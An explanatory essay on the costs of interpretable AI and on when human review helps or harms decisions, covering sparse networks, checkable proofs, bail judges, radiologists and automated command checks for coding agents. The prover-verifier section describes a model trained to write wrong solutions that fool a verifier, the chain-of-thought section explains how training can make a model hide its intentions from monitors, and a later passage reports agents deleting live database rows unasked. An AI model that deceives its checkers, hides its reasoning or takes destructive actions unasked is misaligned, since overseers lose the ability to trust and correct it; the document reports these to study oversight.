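The network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and the hospital's mistake would have been to use it for a different question. More testing on the old records wouldn't have exposed that mistake, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too. A trial of the system in its intended use might have exposed it, but might also have harmed some of the patients. With an interpretable model, a doctor could notice the odd sign beside "asthma" before any trial began. She could also misread it and conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because the model would show her the pattern but not its cause.

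Accuracy in one hospital may also not carry over to another. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Because the word identifies the equipment rather than the state of the patient's lungs, a hospital with different machines could get much worse results. Those who put accuracy first would answer that developers should test a system in many hospitals and keep checking it once it is in use, which is sound advice whether or not the model is interpretable.

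Hatherley and colleagues add that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to take the preference seriously. Suppose doctors alone detect 85 of every 100 tumours. If they use the opaque system from the earlier example for only half of their patients, they will detect about 90 in 100 overall, compared with 92 if they use the interpretable one for everybody. Whether doctors behave this way has to be tested, and the experiments on explanations described earlier suggest that people who accept a system more readily may also accept more of its mistakes.

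### What simple rules provably cost

Mathematicians have worked out how much worse a grouping of similar cases can become when its rules must be simple. Suppose the bank wants to sort its customers into k groups. A standard method, k-medians, chooses k centres and tries to minimise the total distance between customers and the centres of their groups. The boundaries between groups may depend on complicated combinations of income, age and debt, so it can be hard to say why a customer belongs to one group and not another.

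Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues, in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), considered what happens if a short tree of questions has to define the groups. Each question compares one feature with a threshold, such as "Is her income above 30,000 euros?", and k groups need k − 1 such thresholds. The "price of explainability" is the worst-case value of

cost of the best grouping by a tree ÷ cost of the best grouping of any kind.

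Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians this price is at most

1 + H(k − 1), where H(k − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1).

For four groups, the limit is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 2.83. It rises slowly, to 3.83 for ten groups and 6.18 for a hundred.

The limit comes from a procedure that starts with a good unrestricted grouping and adds random thresholds, each separating some of the centres, until every centre has its own branch of the tree. The procedure then assigns each customer to the centre on her branch. The grouping gets worse when a threshold falls between a customer and her original centre, because she ends up with a centre farther away.

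Take a customer who is 1 unit from her own centre and 100 units from each of three others, and suppose each centre differs from her in a different feature. A random threshold is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, so the first cuts her off from her own centre with probability 1/301. If it removes a distant centre instead, the next does so with probability 1/201, and the last with probability 1/101. Altogether she has about a 1.8 per cent chance of ending up 100 units from her centre, so

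average distance = 0.982 × 1 + 0.018 × 100 ≈ 2.8.

As the three distant centres move farther away, this average approaches 2.83. Gupta and colleagues showed that no arrangement of centres is worse for the random procedure. Since the procedure's average cost stays within the limit, the cost of at least one tree must too.

The limit of 2.83 is an upper bound, not a prediction. Random thresholds can come very close to it, but carefully chosen ones might do much better on the same customers, and Gupta and colleagues note that a tree can often group practical data well. However, they also proved that for some data, when k is large, every possible tree has a clustering cost about ln k times that of the best unrestricted grouping, so no future algorithm can avoid that increase. (The natural logarithm, ln k, grows at the same rate as the harmonic sum.)

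Better mathematics has removed much of the rest. The ceiling that Dasgupta and colleagues proved in 2020 grew in proportion to the number of groups, but within three years researchers had proved one that grows only logarithmically. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) shows how to guarantee the same ceiling without relying on chance, in a reasonable time if either the number of features or the number of groups is fixed. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that a standard way of building decision trees could produce arbitrarily bad groupings, so a bank that tried only that method might wrongly blame the tree format for the poor results.

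The loss from using simple rules also depends on how one counts mistakes. Another common method, k-means, squares the distances, so being 100 units from a centre counts 10,000 times as much as being 1 unit away. Under k-means, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to k. The same simple rules can therefore lose little by one measure and a lot by another. None of these results shows how much accuracy the bank would lose by scoring loans with simple rules, because predicting who will repay is a different task from grouping similar customers.

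### Gaming, secrecy and speed

An interpretable model is easier to game if the people it scores can see it. Rudin replies that a model open to gaming was probably poorly designed. If a bank's score rewards people for paying bills on time, publishing it should lead more people to pay on time, which is what the bank wants.

This works for inputs that people can improve only by becoming better borrowers. But many useful inputs are only signs of something else. If a bank checks every transfer above 1,000 euros for fraud and announces the limit, a thief can avoid the check by sending 990. Rudin argues from principle and doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose when they are disclosed, so the size of that loss remains unknown. It probably varies widely between credit scoring, where applicants' interests partly match the bank's, and fraud detection, where thieves' interests don't.

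The bank can show its loan officer every rule for oversight without publishing the rules, though applicants then can't look for mistakes themselves. The company that sells the model has more to lose. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that it would be interpretable if it weren't a trade secret, and a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could work out the predictions themselves.

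A simple model can be fast. A computer can apply three rules almost instantly, in far less time than it needs to run a large neural network. A system becomes slower mainly when a person has to read and approve what it does, and that delay comes from the supervision rather than the model's form. Language models are an exception, because some ways of making them easier to follow require much more computation for every answer.

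### Putting named concepts inside a network

Nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation, so researchers have tried to build some understandable structure into neural networks. One approach is the concept bottleneck, which makes a network describe a case in human terms before it gives an answer:

input → named concepts → output.

A loan model of this kind might first estimate "stable income" and "heavy debts" from the file, then calculate the score as a weighted sum of the two. If the officer saw that the model had marked a hospital consultant's income as unstable, she could correct that estimate and get a new score.

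Somebody has to label many examples with the concepts, and the network loses any useful information that the list of concepts leaves out. Later designs add a second channel for that information. This preserves accuracy, but the officer can't read the part of the score that comes through the second channel.

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model passes its computation through more than 33,000 named concepts just before it produces each word. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added and can turn a concept up or down.

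Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer at a wide range of sizes. The layer made the models somewhat worse for a given amount of computing, but the difference stayed small and did not grow with model size. The layer took up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters and, by their estimate, would take up less than 1 per cent in the largest models. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differed in how much training they had.

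These are Guide Labs' own figures, and they leave out the expense of first building a system to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with concepts. A user can see that the concept "legal advice" contributed to a word, but the concept layer sits near the end of the network, and the much larger part before it remains as hard to follow as any other network.

Seeing a model's concepts may not let people fix its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, and concluded that methods working on the models' internals could not correct the models' errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect. If that holds more widely, an overseer could accept the modest loss that comes with a concept layer and see an error more clearly, but still have no reliable way to remove it.

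### Networks with most of their connections removed

OpenAI researchers have gone much further towards a network that people can follow from start to finish, but they gave up far more to do it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so the model could not spread one idea across many neurons.

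For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task alone. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 components and 9 connections. One component detected the opening mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a further step copied this information to the end of the text. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuits.

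In another circuit, the model decided whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Studying the sparse model thus revealed a weakness in models that nobody could read directly. The researchers did not fix it, but a developer who knows why a model fails can at least test for the failure or add suitable training examples.

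Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce this, but they consider part of the inefficiency fundamental and think sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took a researcher about a day of work, and circuits for more complex behaviour might be too large for anyone to follow.

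The trade-off isn't fixed, however. Removing more weights from a model of a given size made it easier to interpret but less capable. When the researchers made the model larger and kept the number of remaining weights the same, it improved in both respects. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of remaining weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

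Sparse models can also help people study ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with links that translated between their internal states. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed what the dense model wrote. The results are preliminary, but it might be practical to build a small readable model of one important behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, even where a readable version of the whole system would take too much computing.

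### The price of answers that people can check

An overseer often needs to know only whether an answer is right, and she can use a clear solution to check that without understanding the network that wrote it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family for solving school mathematics problems correctly, regardless of how it wrote its working. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

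Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, whose task was to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Sometimes the large model had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and sometimes a wrong one that would fool it. The verifier learned from both kinds. The researchers wanted it to have a high catch rate and a low false override rate even against a model trained to deceive it.

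People also found the honest solutions easier to judge. By the end of training, these were as clear as the solutions the model wrote before it, and more often correct. But the model was less accurate than one trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the checkable model was correct 60 per cent of the time and the model trained only for right answers 80 per cent.

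Such a loss can be worth accepting, but the checks have to be much better to make up for it. On 1,000 problems, the less readable model would make 200 mistakes and the checkable one 400. If people caught 30 per cent of the first model's mistakes, 140 would get through. They would have to catch more than 65 per cent of the checkable model's mistakes to let fewer through, and that model would still solve 200 fewer problems.

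Much of this cost may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had limited the model by making it find the answer and justify it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two tasks by training one model to solve problems and then a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer.

| Model in Kim and Lee's test | Correct answers |
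|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the test covered only small, older models and one kind of problem. Kim and Lee did not ask people to check the translated solutions, and report only that these generally became shorter and better structured. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

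The translator gave the same answer as the solver in 99.8 per cent of cases, but its text needn't describe how the solver found that answer. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. A loan refusal has no such proof, so a neat translated justification could persuade the officer without giving her anything to verify. The bank would also lack the known right answers that both training methods require.

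### Keeping the reasoning informative

A chain of thought sometimes reveals what a model is doing, so a developer may want to keep it useful. The usual proposal is to leave it out of the training reward. Suppose the loan model writes, "His surname suggests he won't repay." If the developer penalises such sentences, the model can avoid the penalty by ceasing either to use surnames or to mention them. A reader of the new chains of thought couldn't tell which had happened. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on this text could make a model's intentions harder to see and might also reduce its accuracy.

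A developer that leaves the text alone gives up a direct way to correct bad reasoning and has to tolerate text that may be rambling, wrong or offensive. If it doesn't want customers to read that text, it needs a second, tidier account, which may leave out the most revealing parts. Longer chains of reasoning were generally easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests, but a model needs more computing to write them. A developer might also have to forgo designs that need less written reasoning, like GPT-6 Astra's looped Transformers. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee quantify any of these drawbacks.

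A model's written working can become unintelligible even when training rewards only the final answer, as happened in the first experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. They could have stopped training earlier and kept a clearer but less accurate model, but they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

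## Does a person with the final say make decisions better or worse?

A person with the final say usually improves decisions when she is more accurate than the system and makes them worse when she is less accurate. Some less accurate reviewers still improve decisions because they can tell which outputs to reject. A model that is easy to understand may help a loan officer do this, but she still has to overrule it in the right cases and accept its output in the rest.

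### When review removes more errors than it adds

The condition given earlier for review to reduce errors can be written as

e × c > (1 − e) × f,

where e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate.

Suppose the bank's model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. The officer catches 20 per cent of the wrong decisions and overrides 1 per cent of the right ones. She corrects 20 of the 100 errors but turns 99 of the 9,900 right decisions into errors, so the total rises from 100 to 179. At ninety seconds a file, reviewing them all takes her 250 hours.

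For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. Here only 20 of 119 are. The same officer would have been useful with a worse model:

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Removed | Added | Errors after review | Highest false override rate that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 890 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 99 | 179 | 0.20% |
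| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 100 | 108 | 0.02% |

As the model improves, the person with the final say has fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to spoil. With an error rate of 1 per cent, she has to be 99 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one to correct as many decisions as she spoils. At 0.1 per cent, she has to be 999 times as likely. As errors became rarer, she would probably also become less likely to override any decision, right or wrong.

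Counting every error equally can give the wrong answer. If a missed error does H units of harm and a false override does h, review reduces harm when e × c × H > (1 − e) × f × h. In the 10,000 decisions, the officer does more good than harm if a missed error is at least five times as harmful as a false override. That could easily be true of an AI agent's commands, since wrongly refusing a command does little harm and a deleted customer database may be impossible to recover. It is harder to believe for loans, where a false override may refuse someone who would have repaid. Using the average harm of an error can also mislead, because the 20 errors she catches may be the obvious, less harmful ones.

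### Knowing when to disagree

A reviewer's two rates depend partly on how good she is at the task herself. *Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 study of ways to combine people and AI, models someone who forms her own view, sees the system's answer and then decides whether to change her mind. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) assumes that she keeps her answer when the two agree and that her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. On these assumptions,

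catch rate = how often she is right alone × how often she then sticks to her answer

false override rate = how often she is wrong alone × how often she then sticks to her answer.

Suppose the officer judges 80 per cent of applicants correctly and the model 95 per cent. If she sticks to her view in half of all disagreements, whether or not she is right, she corrects 40 per cent of the model's errors and overrides 10 per cent of its correct decisions. In 1,000 files, she removes 20 errors and adds 95. To break even, she would have to stick to her view almost five times as often when she is right as when she is wrong.

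If she can't tell those cases apart at all, the break-even condition is that she must be more accurate than the model. Even then, the two together can't do better than she would alone. They can do better than either alone only if she knows, at least some of the time, when to disagree.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

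On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23) but better than people alone (g = 0.64). The statistic g is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. The first difference is small and the second is medium to large. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

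Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern. Both used the same participant pool, the same interface and equally accurate AIs.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The formulas above allow a rough check, assuming people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. The hotel participants could have reached 69 per cent by siding with the AI in a random 78 per cent of disagreements, so their result is not evidence that they knew when the AI was wrong. The bird participants could not have scored above 81 per cent by choosing at random, so they must have been selective. They would have scored about 95 per cent if they had always chosen the right answer when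 either they or the AI had it.

Results varied very widely around these averages, and most of the experiments scored only overall accuracy or something like it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may still be worth including, even if the AI is more accurate on average. The comparison with people alone also matters where the law forbids full automation, though they found signs that journals had favoured positive results on that comparison. Results were also worse for decisions than for creative work such as writing, where the average result was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

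### Reviewers who never learn the result

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

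Feedback made the most difference when the AI gave explanations. With both, human-AI combinations tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). This fits the earlier finding that people often accept persuasive reasons for wrong advice. With feedback, someone who repeatedly sees good-sounding reasons given for wrong answers can learn to discount them.

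The evidence for this is tentative. The positive figure rests on 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. No experiment in the set compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang worked around this problem in a study of 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent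 of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

The method relies on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random within each shift. Judges on the same shift therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again. They extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate how often defendants would have done either if all of them had gone free. They repeated the estimate for defendants below each of a series of risk scores, which gave the algorithm's results at different release rates. They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so a strict judge didn't look better or worse merely for being strict.

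At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested. If everybody had been released, an estimated 14.7 per cent would have done so, which means the people the judges jailed were, on average, no riskier than those they let go.

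When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weighting allows for the possibility that judges were trying to prevent the worst crimes rather than the most incidents.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed from their colleagues in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence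 while on release.

This skill lasted from a judge's early cases to her later ones. If the early cases suggested that she would do 1 point worse than the algorithm, she did 0.69 points worse, on average, in the later ones. Neither experience nor a law degree predicted this skill, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A court would struggle to use these results to choose which judges may override the algorithm, because most estimates for individual judges are too noisy. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the evidence about the better judges as suggestive because the study included only 62 judges.

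The setting may also have been unfavourable to human judgement. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings rarely lasted as long as five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. Someone who interviews each applicant for half an hour might do better.

Public pressure didn't make the judges more selective. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. The rate returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

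A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without telling her anything new about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A reviewer who has that reason to follow the advice isn't giving an independent second opinion.

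### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Radiologists have more information than the bail judges did. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also got an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray. Many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

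The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates towards them, but on average became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. Confident predictions that a condition was absent made the radiologists more accurate, while uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

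Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as separate evidence even though both had looked at the same image. The model that best fits their behaviour is roughly

new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × weight of the AI's evidence,

where the weight of the evidence is how far the AI's log-odds are above or below those for an average patient.

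Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30 per cent. The AI gives the same estimate, based only on the same shadow, so she should stay at 30. But because 30 per cent is well above the average, she treats the AI's estimate as further evidence of disease and raises her own to about 40. Giving the AI more weight would make this particular mistake worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same kind of double counting to explain how advice from an accurate AI can leave a person worse off than no advice.

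Even so, 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI's help. In later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. The break-even condition would lead us to expect this, because a reviewer has to know when her own answer is likely to be right. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, for most patients, it would be better to leave the diagnosis to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

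### Do newer models change the picture?

The pooled experiments ended in mid-2023, and the X-ray system dates from 2019. More recently, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in 2025, with more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9 per cent of them, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. A rule that chose between the two answers according to how confident the AI and the people were was right on 69.3 per cent.

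People could add little, because they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. If people's mistakes and the AI's had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 15 per cent, so people tended to fail on questions that the AI also got wrong. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions to hand over to people, since it was often as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

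Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7, a lead of less than one question in a test of 122. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, and the gain on those it got wrong was too small to distinguish from chance.

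The participants weren't specialists in most of these subjects, so we can't infer much from the results about an expert reviewing work in her own field. People came closest to matching the AI at spotting deception, which matters a good deal for oversight. On one of the three deception tests, their majority answer was slightly more accurate than the AI's.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from people who answered questions in teams with AI systems. People alone got little more than a third of the questions right, while the teams got 81.7 per cent. Even a perfect choice of the best AI on the team for each question would have got only about three-quarters. Outright overrides were rare, as only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both of the AI responses on offer. Most of the benefit came from people who dropped a wrong first guess for a right answer from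 an AI, which doesn't test whether the same people would stop a single system whose answer was wrong.

Giving a reviewer the system's evidence but not its verdict may help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of AI help in a fact-checking experiment, using cases on which the AI had low confidence. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, people who saw only the evidence it had gathered and search results were right 79.3 per cent of the time, up from 71.3 per cent without help. When the verdict was wrong, seeing the evidence did not measurably reduce accuracy. The loan officer's bank could similarly show her the three late payments that the model relied on without showing her its verdict, "refuse".

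## When is it better to take people out of the operation?

It is better to take people out of an operation when they catch too few errors to make up for the delays they cause and the correct decisions they wrongly overturn, provided that something else can contain the remaining errors. People can still decide beforehand what the system is allowed to do and review its work afterwards.

The loan officer spends 250 hours reviewing 10,000 scores, and she corrects 20 errors but changes 99 right decisions to wrong ones. Without her, the bank's applicants would get faster decisions, and 79 fewer of them would be wrong. Applicants would also lose the assurance of human review, which was never worth much. While she signs every refusal, her managers can believe that somebody is catching the model's errors, and may spend less on testing it. An applicant who hears that "a member of staff reviewed your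 case" may not bother to appeal.

### The control problem

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites Zerilli and colleagues (2019) on the "control problem", in which people become complacent and rely too much on decision software even though they keep formal authority. The problem is worst when a system makes too many errors to go unchecked but few enough that its overseer stops looking for them. If it fails often, she has a reason to stay alert, and if it almost never fails, her inattention does little harm.

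Few organisations would want to respond by keeping a system so poor that nobody trusts it. They could instead divide the work, giving the machine only the parts it does nearly perfectly and people absorbing work in the rest. For example, the bank's model might check the payment records while the officer interviews applicants. But people who are busy with one task tend to watch an automated one less, so the machine's part has to be safe without them, and dividing the work still means removing people from some of it.

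The remaining option is to wait until the system is better than a skilled person and then let it run unsupervised. But "better than a person" is a lower standard than "nearly perfect", and the two are easy to confuse. A system that finds 95 tumours in 100 is better than a doctor who finds 90, and still misses five. Comparing their records shows which should do the job if only one can. To decide whether the doctor should check the system's work, a hospital has to compare the system alone with the system and the doctor together, using the break-even condition from the previous section.

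### Who takes the blame

An overseer who can't prevent harm may still be blamed for it. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, and argues that the human version protects the technology's reputation by letting the blame fall on the nearest person.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. Part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have recovered if the operators hadn't intervened.

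Removing the operators would have prevented their mistake with the pumps, but Elish tells the story to point out earlier failures that removing them would not have prevented. Other people had designed the control room without the gauge, kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging, and left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two at the controls had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the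 icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. Elish adds that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. A manufacturer can therefore meet the standard with an autopilot that leaves the most difficult situations to the pilot.

Elish draws on a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so her work doesn't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. Unfair blame isn't by itself a reason to remove the pilot, because courts could hold the manufacturer responsible instead, and better instruments might let the pilot prevent the crash.

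Removing the overseer raises the opposite worry, that nobody will answer for the harm. Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25, suggests this isn't inevitable. In the 1980s, a software error in this radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer and its software. But the accidents did not become public until nearly two years after the first overdose. A bank that removes its loan officer should therefore name in advance who must investigate complaints and who pays for mistakes. Otherwise the bank, the scoring company and the supplier of the credit records can each blame the others.

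### An automated check instead of approval prompts

Anthropic removed people from a routine part of oversight in 2026, when it made an automated check the default for many users of Claude Code. The check reads each command the agent proposes and allows or blocks it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The check had caught far more planted dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers described earlier, but those testers weren't doing their own work.

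Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

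Users were not assigned to the two modes at random and may have used them for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who lets the check handle most of his work but verifies each step by hand when he is changing live infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, which makes manual approval look worse than it is.

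The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, including 63 harmful ones, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the modes were equally dangerous. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

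The gain in speed is easier to believe, though its size is uncertain. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who adopted the check submit about 25 per cent more code changes. According to Vorwerck, the agent also works nine times longer between interruptions. However, keen users may have adopted the check first, and more code changes don't necessarily mean better software.

The makers of an automated check can improve it for everybody at once, faster than any company could retrain all its users. The company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened its check in response. The check's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

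Mitchell and colleagues would rather equip overseers than remove them. They argue that tests before release can't cover everything an agent might do, because its makers designed it to choose its own steps, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. This is a good argument for checking actions as they happen, but it doesn't follow that a person has to do the checking. Anthropic's check also works in real time, and it doesn't get tired. A person is more useful when she has information the check lacks, for example that the "old" database is the only copy of last year's accounts.

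### Cars without drivers

Driverless cars offer much more data, some of it from outside the companies that run them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* summarises a July 2026 study by its publisher, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove without anyone at the wheel between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 64 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so the driverless rate was 68 per cent lower. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

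The results apply to limited areas of four cities and leave out motorways, as Collision Repair Mag points out. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, which is too few to judge by.

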